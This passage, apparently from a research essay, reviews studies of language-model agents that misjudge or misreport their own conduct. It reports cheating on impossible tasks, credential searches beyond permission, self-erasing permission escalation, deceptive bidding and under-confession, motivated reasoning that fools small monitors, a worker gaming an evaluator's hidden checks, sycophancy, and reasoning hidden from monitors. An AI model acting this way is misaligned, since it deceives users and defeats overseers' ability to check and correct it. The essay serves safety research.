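| | Calmer | Less cheating |
| Early Mythos Preview, destructive actions | More peaceful or relaxed | More destruction |
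| | More frustrated or paranoid | Less destruction |

The findings are compatible because they concern different mistakes. A model about to delete the wrong files needs to pause and check, whereas one that has failed many times at an impossible task has usually done plenty of thinking, and more pressure to succeed may lead it to cheat. The result for "nervous" fits this explanation, since nervousness may make a model hesitate and so avoid a rash act. Hesp and colleagues' simulated rat also became more careful after a shock. Making a model calmer in every situation might therefore reduce cheating but increase carelessness.

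The experiments on destructive actions come closest to showing an effect on what the model considers. Anthropic thinks deliberation helps because it makes the risks more salient to the model. If so, positive emotion works partly through sampling, because the model acts before considering evidence it could easily have found. This resembles Byrnes's account of people who stop looking for flaws too early, except that the model can stop even when no conclusion is unwelcome.

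Other evidence suggests that the model often represents the risk and goes ahead anyway. In one case, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys that it had no permission to use. Its activations showed that it represented the search as risky, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the user's task outweighed this assessment. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. The failure in these cases seems to lie in how the model acts on its assessment, so they don't amount to self-deception.

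### Emotions or situations

The vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the model mainly represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has left, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from emotional stories will partly match these features. The "desperate" vector would then be an imperfect measure of whether an agent has no way out.

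Peiris's best evidence comes from the effects of unrelated vectors. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, but steering Mythos Preview with either made it think more and take fewer destructive actions. This makes sense if both vectors push the model to treat its situation as one that calls for care. In the impossible proof example, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose near the end, as the model confidently presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris argues that the vectors followed the change from being stuck to presenting finished work. But a person who wrongly believes they have succeeded will also be satisfied, so an emotional explanation works as well.

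Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, then strengthening it should have made the model sound desperate. This is unconvincing because people can act out of desperation while sounding composed. At one point Peiris writes that steering with "desperate" changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, whereas Anthropic found that it increased cheating, sometimes with no change in tone.

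The proposal is relevant to whether the vectors affect perception. If the "desperate" vector represents having no way out, adding it may make the model misjudge its options and cheat more as a result. If the vector represents an emotion, it could increase cheating even when the model judges its options accurately. The probability test would also help distinguish these cases, for example by asking a steered model how likely it is that an honest solution exists.

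Peiris suggests a different test, based on two cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model gave itself forbidden permissions using code that then erased itself. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to a problem, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both cases with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features without starting from a list of emotions, and found that features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. It didn't report emotion vector readings for either case.

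If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of deception. That result wouldn't settle whether desperation causes cheating on programming tasks, since different kinds of misbehaviour can have different causes. Peiris also asks whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, the vector's rise can't have started the cheating.

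### Monitoring emotion-like activity

Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors during training or deployment. A spike in the "desperate" or "panic" vector could prompt a closer look at what the model is doing. Many kinds of problem behavior might cause the same spike, so the monitor wouldn't need a list of them all.

Monitoring emotion vectors could also detect states that a model's words don't show. In tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the vector readings with another model's ratings of the emotion in each reply. The two agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. During training, signs of distress have sometimes led Anthropic to badly posed tasks.

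An alarm would often be false, though. If 1% of sessions involved cheating, and "desperate" spiked in 80% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 14% of the sessions with a spike would involve cheating. This is acceptable if a spike only triggers further checks, but not if it counts as proof. A monitor for distress would also miss the relaxed states that preceded destructive actions, and a monitor for both would also need information about what the model was doing at the time.

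Strengthening a feature associated with risky behavior doesn't always make a model more dangerous. When researchers moderately strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in Mythos Preview, the model became more likely to refuse to search for passwords, and searched for them less. Anthropic thinks such features can lead a model to consider a risky action when they are weakly active and trigger a refusal when they are strongly active.

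Another danger is that developers might train a model until it stops setting off the alarms. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to hide them while the underlying representations remain. It prefers models that express these states openly, and suggests shaping the states earlier by including examples of composure under pressure in the training text.

Monitoring would not by itself correct a biased belief. A reading of "desperate" in a language model indicates a state that can affect its behaviour but, unlike the mood in Eldar and Niv's equations, does not show how far to adjust any particular estimate.

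### Showing an agent its own state

Some designers add an explicit affect variable instead of looking for one inside the model. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks, with lasting memory and safety checks on its actions. After every cycle of work, the software calculates scores from 0 to 100 for desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and pressure. The agent sees these scores in its instructions at the start of the next cycle.

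Brady took the idea from Anthropic's research, but Springdrift has no access to the model's activations. It infers the scores from events such as tool failures, repeated attempts and blocked replies. Blocked replies raise the desperation score the most, because an agent that can't deliver finished work may start looking for shortcuts. One blocked reply raises it by 30 points, two in a row by 55 and three by 80.

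Calm changes slowly. Its target is 85, minus 15 for each failed tool and 20 for each action that a safety check rejects, and each cycle it moves 15% of the way to the target:

new calm = 0.85 × old calm + 0.15 × target

If one rejection per cycle holds the target at 65, calm falls from 85 to 82 after one cycle and to about 69 after ten. A sudden fault therefore produces high desperation while calm is still high, and prolonged trouble eventually lowers calm too.

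The scores meet the definition of an internal state variable, since they affect what the agent reads and calm carries over between cycles. Unlike the heartbeat of Allen and colleagues' simulated agent, they don't change the quality of the agent's evidence. The agent's possible responses include reducing the scope of its task, asking the operator for help and doing nothing.

Showing an agent these scores could also make matters worse. The agent may already have seen the failures they summarise, so it might count them twice. And since emotion vectors respond to emotional text, the words "desperation 80%" might make a model's "desperate" vector more active. If that led to more shortcuts and more blocked replies, the score would rise again. Brady doesn't test for this feedback loop. An experiment could compare agents that see accurate scores, false scores and no scores.

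Brady's design limits the harm that such a loop could do by not letting the scores adjust the agent's safety thresholds. Earlier designs allowed this, but Brady removed the feature because an agent under pressure might have loosened its own checks. Brady also acknowledges that the scores will stay low if the agent is under pressure but its work looks clean. They would therefore miss cases like Sonnet 4.5 cheating while appearing composed.

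Springdrift ran for 23 days with one operator. Brady reports tests of its memory search and its rules for resolving ethical conflicts, but no experiment that isolates the effect of the affect scores. The main evidence for them is one incident in April 2026, when a bug made a safety check block every reply. The desperation score rose from 0 to 80 over two cycles while the calm score stayed at 83, which correctly suggested a sudden fault. The operator then found and fixed the bug. But elsewhere in the report, Brady writes that the affect monitor failed to detect a run of blocked replies because it didn't yet have access to those decisions, which Brady later fixed. The two passages conflict if they describe the same incident.

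### Learning what matters to a user

An affect variable can also determine what an agent notices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) proposes a personal assistant that stays with its user all day and judges when to act. It might receive a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. To decide which matters most, it would consult an "affective-conative profile". "Affective" here refers to how significant something is, and "conative" to the inclination to act on it. Dias Ferreira uses both terms to describe what the system does, without claiming that it would have feelings.

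The profile determines what the agent pays attention to, what it prioritizes, and whether it acts, asks, waits or stays silent. It can start from general assumptions, such as that deadlines and danger matter, and then adapt to a particular user. It can also change the agent's behavior in response to signs such as low confidence or repeated corrections. The agent would draw on evidence about the outside world, its own condition and the user's condition. It can only infer the user's condition from traces such as tone of voice or slow replies, so Dias Ferreira wants those estimates to remain uncertain and open to correction.

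Such a profile would bias sampling by design, which is legitimate when attention is limited, but it could also entrench mistakes. If the agent wrongly concludes that its user doesn't care about messages from the school and stops passing them on, the user won't know to complain, and the agent may take their silence as confirmation. Dias Ferreira warns that unrestricted adaptation could reinforce incorrect inferences in this way, manipulate the user's emotions or turn into surveillance.

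The proposed safeguard is a mandate, a set of permissions that the user grants and can withdraw. What the agent learns must not change those permissions, and the agent must never expand its authority because of task pressure or a wish to avoid correction. The mandate limits what a mistaken agent can do, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. The agent could therefore occasionally show its user a random selection of the messages it had held back, so that the user could correct a wrong inference. Dias Ferreira's paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether such a profile would learn its user's priorities or gradually replace them.

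## Language-model agents that misjudge their own conduct

An overseer can ask an agent whether it behaved honestly or finished its work, but optimising the agent for a goal might distort its answers. For example, an agent that learns to win by misleading people might stop counting what it does as misleading. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in language-model agents that competed for contracts and revised their own strategies.

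### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's job. In one, the client wants an online shop for a clothing brand within 14 days, for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both the deadline and the budget, so both have a reason to lie. The client sees only what the bidders say, while an auditor also sees their real prices, skills and schedules. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

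Even when the agents' initial instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions. Each agent then went through one session, learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions. The underlying model stayed the same. When Qwen3-Max had permission to deceive, this single revision raised its success rate from 12% to 56%.

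To study the agents' self-knowledge, the researchers ran three of the models on ten scenarios, three times each. All the agents had permission to deceive. Before rewriting their instructions, some received no advice, some read that getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputation, and the rest read that they should win at all costs and that deceptive tactics were welcome.

The agents then assessed their own conduct, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the deception found by the auditor that the agent also acknowledged. Recall was 1.00 for every model when it received no advice or was advised to be honest. After the advice to deceive, it fell to 0.67 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max. They never labelled an honest statement as deceptive.

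Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents rationalise their deception, and that competitive pressure can lead them to deceive themselves. But recall fell only in agents whose instructions ranked winning above ethics. Competition alone didn't lower it. The agents without advice also rewrote their instructions to win, and Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of its turns, yet they acknowledged all of their deception.

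The exact figures deserve some caution, partly because each model had only 30 sessions. If each session counted once, a recall of 0.67 would mean about 20 out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. A recall of 1.00 doesn't prove self-knowledge, because an agent that always confessed would get the same score. The paper's measures of deception also appear inconsistent. When each session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but the paper reports 94% of sessions and 70% of turns for Qwen3-Max.

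### Failing to see it or failing to admit it

The agents may have recognised their deception without admitting it. Their mistakes rule out simple confusion, since a confused agent would sometimes call an honest statement deceptive. But an agent would make mistakes only in its own favour whether it was lying or deceiving itself.

Lying is a plausible explanation because the agents were told to win by any means and might have treated a question about their honesty as part of the contest. The paper doesn't include the question the researchers asked, so it is unclear whether the agents had reason to think confessing would put them at a disadvantage.

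When agents did admit to deception, they made excuses for it. Gemini called it a necessary strategic move, Qwen cited its instructions, and Kimi-K2 called it "bluffing". Kimi-K2's excuse suggests another explanation, that some agents defined deception more narrowly than the auditor did. Such an agent can still detect the difference between what is true and what it said, but it labels fewer of its statements deceptive. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion with no loss of sensitivity.

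A better test would ask the agent for facts instead of asking whether it deceived anyone. Suppose the bidder who needs 21 days promises the shop in 14. Researchers could ask it how long the work will take and what it told the client. If it answers "21" and "14" but denies deceiving anyone, it is either using the word "deceive" differently or refusing to confess. If it answers "14" to both, it either believes its own promise or is still lying. Researchers could make a lie less likely by removing the instruction to win before they ask, or by rewarding the agent for agreeing with the auditor. Without such a test, the fall in recall shows that these agents' confessions are unreliable, but not that the agents deceived themselves.

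### When training conflicts with later instructions

Whereas the bidders changed only their instructions, Howe and Carroll (2025) changed the model itself in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, a habit, then instructed it not to follow that habit. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so they could see how it dealt with the conflict.

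In one version, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The researchers then gave it a "constitution", a list of principles under which it should consider the user's intent and the risks. In four other versions, training rewarded one side of a choice, such as a safe option over a risky one or an immediate payoff over a larger one later, and the constitution favored the opposite. For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers trained it on the best and the worst. The models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

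As training went on, the models followed the constitution less often and increasingly twisted its principles to support the answer training had rewarded. One argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to change. Another had to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, reasoning that it might not need the later payoff in a year. Whether models had been trained to be cautious or to take risks, they found reasons to ignore a constitution that favoured the opposite.

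The prompts may have encouraged this. They asked the model for its view of the right answer before it worked through the principles, except in the version with harmful requests. This order invites the model to justify an answer it has already chosen. A stricter prompt that dropped the initial question improved compliance on average, but compliance still fell with training in most versions.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is motivated if the process that produces the answer is biased toward a conclusion, and written reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect that process. A model could therefore give a faithful account of motivated reasoning, and an overseer who checked only for faithfulness would miss the bias.

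To measure motivated reasoning, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them rated 50 examples and gave the same score as Gemini in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. When they reduced the scores to "genuine" and "motivated", agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (this measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Llama 3 8B did much worse at the same task. But Gemini may have treated any argument for a forbidden answer as motivated, which would help explain why its ratings closely followed how often the models broke the constitution.

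The researchers also used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether each answer followed the constitution, both with and without seeing the reasoning. As training progressed, there were more cases where it caught the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. When Gemini was the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases, regardless of how much training the model that wrote the answers had received.

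Companies often use small models as monitors because they are fast and cheap. Sending only the cases a small monitor is unsure about to a larger model won't catch the errors it makes confidently after reading the agent's reasoning. A developer could instead have the small monitor judge every answer twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and send any case where the two verdicts differ to the larger model.

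The trained habit works like a motive here, but the experiments measured only what the models wrote. A model may have learned to write arguments that end in a certain answer without believing that the answer complies with the constitution. The tasks also didn't require written reasoning, so the reasoning may have had little influence on the answers. Each experiment ran once, on one small model, and the training rewarded the unwanted behaviour every time. Howe and Carroll leave open what would happen if only 5% of the training examples were bad.

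### Agents that grade their own work

An agent can also overrate itself without any motive to do so. In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) describes an agent that had to collect every item in an archive without knowing how many the archive held. The agent reported 100% completion after finding 15.9% of them. Xie calls this "denominator blindness". For example, if an archive holds 1,000 items and the agent finds 159, it may count those correctly but assume there are no others, and so calculate its completion as 159 out of 159.

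Xie's remedy is to separate the worker from the evaluator. The worker writes a program to collect the items. The evaluator, a second agent, estimates the total from independent evidence, such as a site map, and writes a program to measure how much of it the worker has found. Neither agent can see the other's code, and an ordinary program without a language model runs both. The system found 98.8% of the items. Part of the improvement may come from better guidance, since the evaluator also told the worker what was missing after each round.

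A separate evaluator can also notice problems that don't show up in the score. In one run the measured coverage was 89%, but the evaluator found that 88.1% of the records had a date where the product's name should have been, and put the true coverage at 33.9%. *AgentEvolver* (2026) calls for independent acceptance tests before drawing strong conclusions about self-improving agents, especially when the same agent proposes and evaluates a change.

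Xie lists four forms of agent "self-deception", but most of them don't require a motive.

| Xie's term | What happens | Is there a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator blindness | The agent assumes it has found everything | No, this is plain error |
| Self-serving evaluation | The agent designs a test that it is sure to pass | Probably |
| Quality-as-completeness | The agent stops once it passes a test that is too weak | Not necessarily |
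| Knowledge contamination | The agent uses a forbidden shortcut and records it as a lesson for later agents | Possibly for the first agent, but not for later ones |

In the self-serving case, an agent might set the total to its own estimate or the number of items collected, whichever is larger. It then scores 100% once it reaches its estimate, however low that is. The agent could still have an innocent reason, since programmers use the same formula to keep percentages from exceeding 100. To check for a motive, one could see whether the agent writes a stricter test for another agent's work than for its own.

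The contamination began when a worker found and ran the evaluator's hidden program, then tailored its solution to the program's checks. The worker recorded this as ordinary advice in notes that later agents would read. Those agents would be misinformed rather than self-deceived. Xie discarded the affected runs and moved the evaluator's files out of the worker's reach.

Shared notes can make an evaluator less independent even when nobody cheats. In another experiment, evaluators estimated how many desktop graphics products Nvidia had released. Without notes from earlier runs, evaluators based on Claude Sonnet gave figures from 320 to 411. With notes, the last three of six runs all gave 266, which Xie takes as a sign that the notes improved judgement. But the last evaluator supported its figure by citing the agreement among earlier runs. If those runs had relied on the same notes, it was counting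 one piece of evidence several times. Any mistake in the notes could become entrenched this way. The experiment can't show whether 266 is wrong, because the right total depends on what counts as a separate product.

### A wrong model without a motive

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from economics, the Berk-Nash equilibrium, to explain how an agent can keep misbehaving because of a false belief that it has no motive to hold. The agent has a limited set of models of the world. It adopts the one that best fits its experience and chooses the best action under that model. That action determines what it experiences next. In equilibrium, the action produces evidence that supports the model used to choose it, even if every model in the set is wrong.

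The main example is an assistant that can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it. Suppose users approve 60% of the time when it agrees and 80% of the time when it corrects them. In all of the assistant's models, these two percentages add up to 100%, so it can't represent users who like both responses. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, it sees 80%, infers that agreeing would get 20%, and keeps correcting. Both habits are stable, even though correcting gets more approval.

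An assistant that has tried both responses estimates the approval for agreeing as

share of agreements × 0.6 + share of corrections × 0.2

The assistant prefers to agree when this value is above 0.5, which happens when more than 75% of its past responses were agreements. An assistant that starts out agreeable enough will therefore never learn that correcting people works better.

If users usually dislike both corrections and agreements, the assistant doesn't settle into either habit. Trying one makes the other look better, so it switches back and forth. If users approve of more than half of its corrections and fewer than half of its agreements, honesty is the only lasting outcome. An assistant that could estimate the two approval rates separately would become honest whenever corrections had the higher rate.

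Xu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on six language models, showing each model its last ten interactions. The models' behaviour broadly matched the predictions. They were reliably honest where the theory predicted honesty, switched most often when approval was low for both responses, and varied a lot between runs when approval was high for both. But a model that repeated whatever had just worked and switched after a failure would behave in much the same way, so the results don't show that the models made the mistake the theory describes.

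In another experiment, agents could report a weakness in a security system for 10 points or exploit it for 100, but they lost 100 points if security caught them. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, exploiting the weakness is worth 100 − 200*p* points on average, so reporting is better when *p* is above 0.45. Now suppose the true risk is 80%, but the agent can't believe in a risk above 10%, however often it fails. Even when it believes the risk is 10%, it expects to gain an average of 80 points each time it exploits the weakness, but it actually loses an average of 60.

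Agents made 50 choices at each of 11 evenly spaced risk levels from 0 to 100%, with ten repetitions per model. Overconfident agents exploited the weakness almost every time, even when capture was certain and 50 attempts would lose 5,000 points, while 50 reports would earn 500. Pessimistic agents almost never tried it, even when there was no risk. Agents with beliefs between 10% and 60% tried it less often as the risk rose, but many continued when the risk was above 45%.

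Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends on which beliefs it can form, not on the actual risk. However, they created these beliefs with prompts, telling the overconfident agents that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The near-constant exploiting therefore mainly shows that the models followed instructions. It illustrates what a fixed false belief can do, but not that models form such beliefs themselves.

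The paper also plays down penalties, although its formula shows that they matter. An agent that puts the risk at 10% expects to gain 90 points minus a tenth of the penalty by exploiting the weakness. Raising the penalty from 100 to more than 800 would stop the agent if it knew about the change. An overseer who can't correct an agent's belief may therefore still be able to change its behaviour.

The overconfident agent's preferences play no part in its belief about the risk, so it isn't deceiving itself. Removing its reason to want a low risk wouldn't correct the belief, though it might in a motivated agent. The overconfident agent needs a set of models that includes the true one. Xu and colleagues instead propose building agents that can't believe the risk is low. Such agents might act safely, but if an overseer asked the pessimistic agent about a harmless situation, it would still report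 a risk above 90%.

### What strong self-deception would look like in a model

In strong self-deception, a language model would have accurate information in its activations while a false belief guided its reasoning. Suppose an agent bidding for a job needs 21 days but promises to finish in 14. If it also makes a work plan that the client will never see, that plan would help show whether the agent believes its promise.

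| | Do its activations represent 21 days as true? | Days in its private plan | Days it promises | Private plan if it had no reason to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Honest mistake | No | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Weak self-deception | No | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| Strong self-deception | Yes | 14 | 14 | 21 |

The activations are the hardest part to interpret. The bidder has read its real schedule in its instructions, so its activations may contain the number 21 regardless of what it believes. Researchers would need a probe that distinguishes what the model treats as true from what it has only read, trained on questions in which the model has no stake. They would also need to show that the model can use the accurate information, for example by altering that information and checking whether the model's behaviour on another task changes. If the bidder suspected that the client might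 see its plan, it could have written the plan to deceive the client too.

None of these studies meets this test. Ying and colleagues examined only what models wrote, as did Howe and Carroll. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) comes closest. It gave models questions with hints, then trained probes to detect when a model followed the hint but justified its answer on other grounds. The probes could predict this before the model wrote any reasoning, and detect it afterwards even when the written reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

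That result shows that activations can reveal influences that the text leaves out. But detecting that a hint caused an answer doesn't show that the model represented the right answer. To show that, a probe would have to find the right answer in the activations while the model relied on the wrong one in later steps. Researchers would also have to show that a motive kept the two answers separate, and a tendency to follow hints may not count as a motive.

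Such tests may become harder to run because the written reasoning of newer models is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

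According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

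A model that can do this much work without writing it down could consider the 21 days, settle on 14 and write only 14. Researchers therefore couldn't treat the absence of 21 from its written reasoning as evidence that it held a false belief. They would have to rely more on probes and on the model's behavior. Written reasoning may still be useful in very long tasks, because it is harder for a model to keep something out of it for that long.
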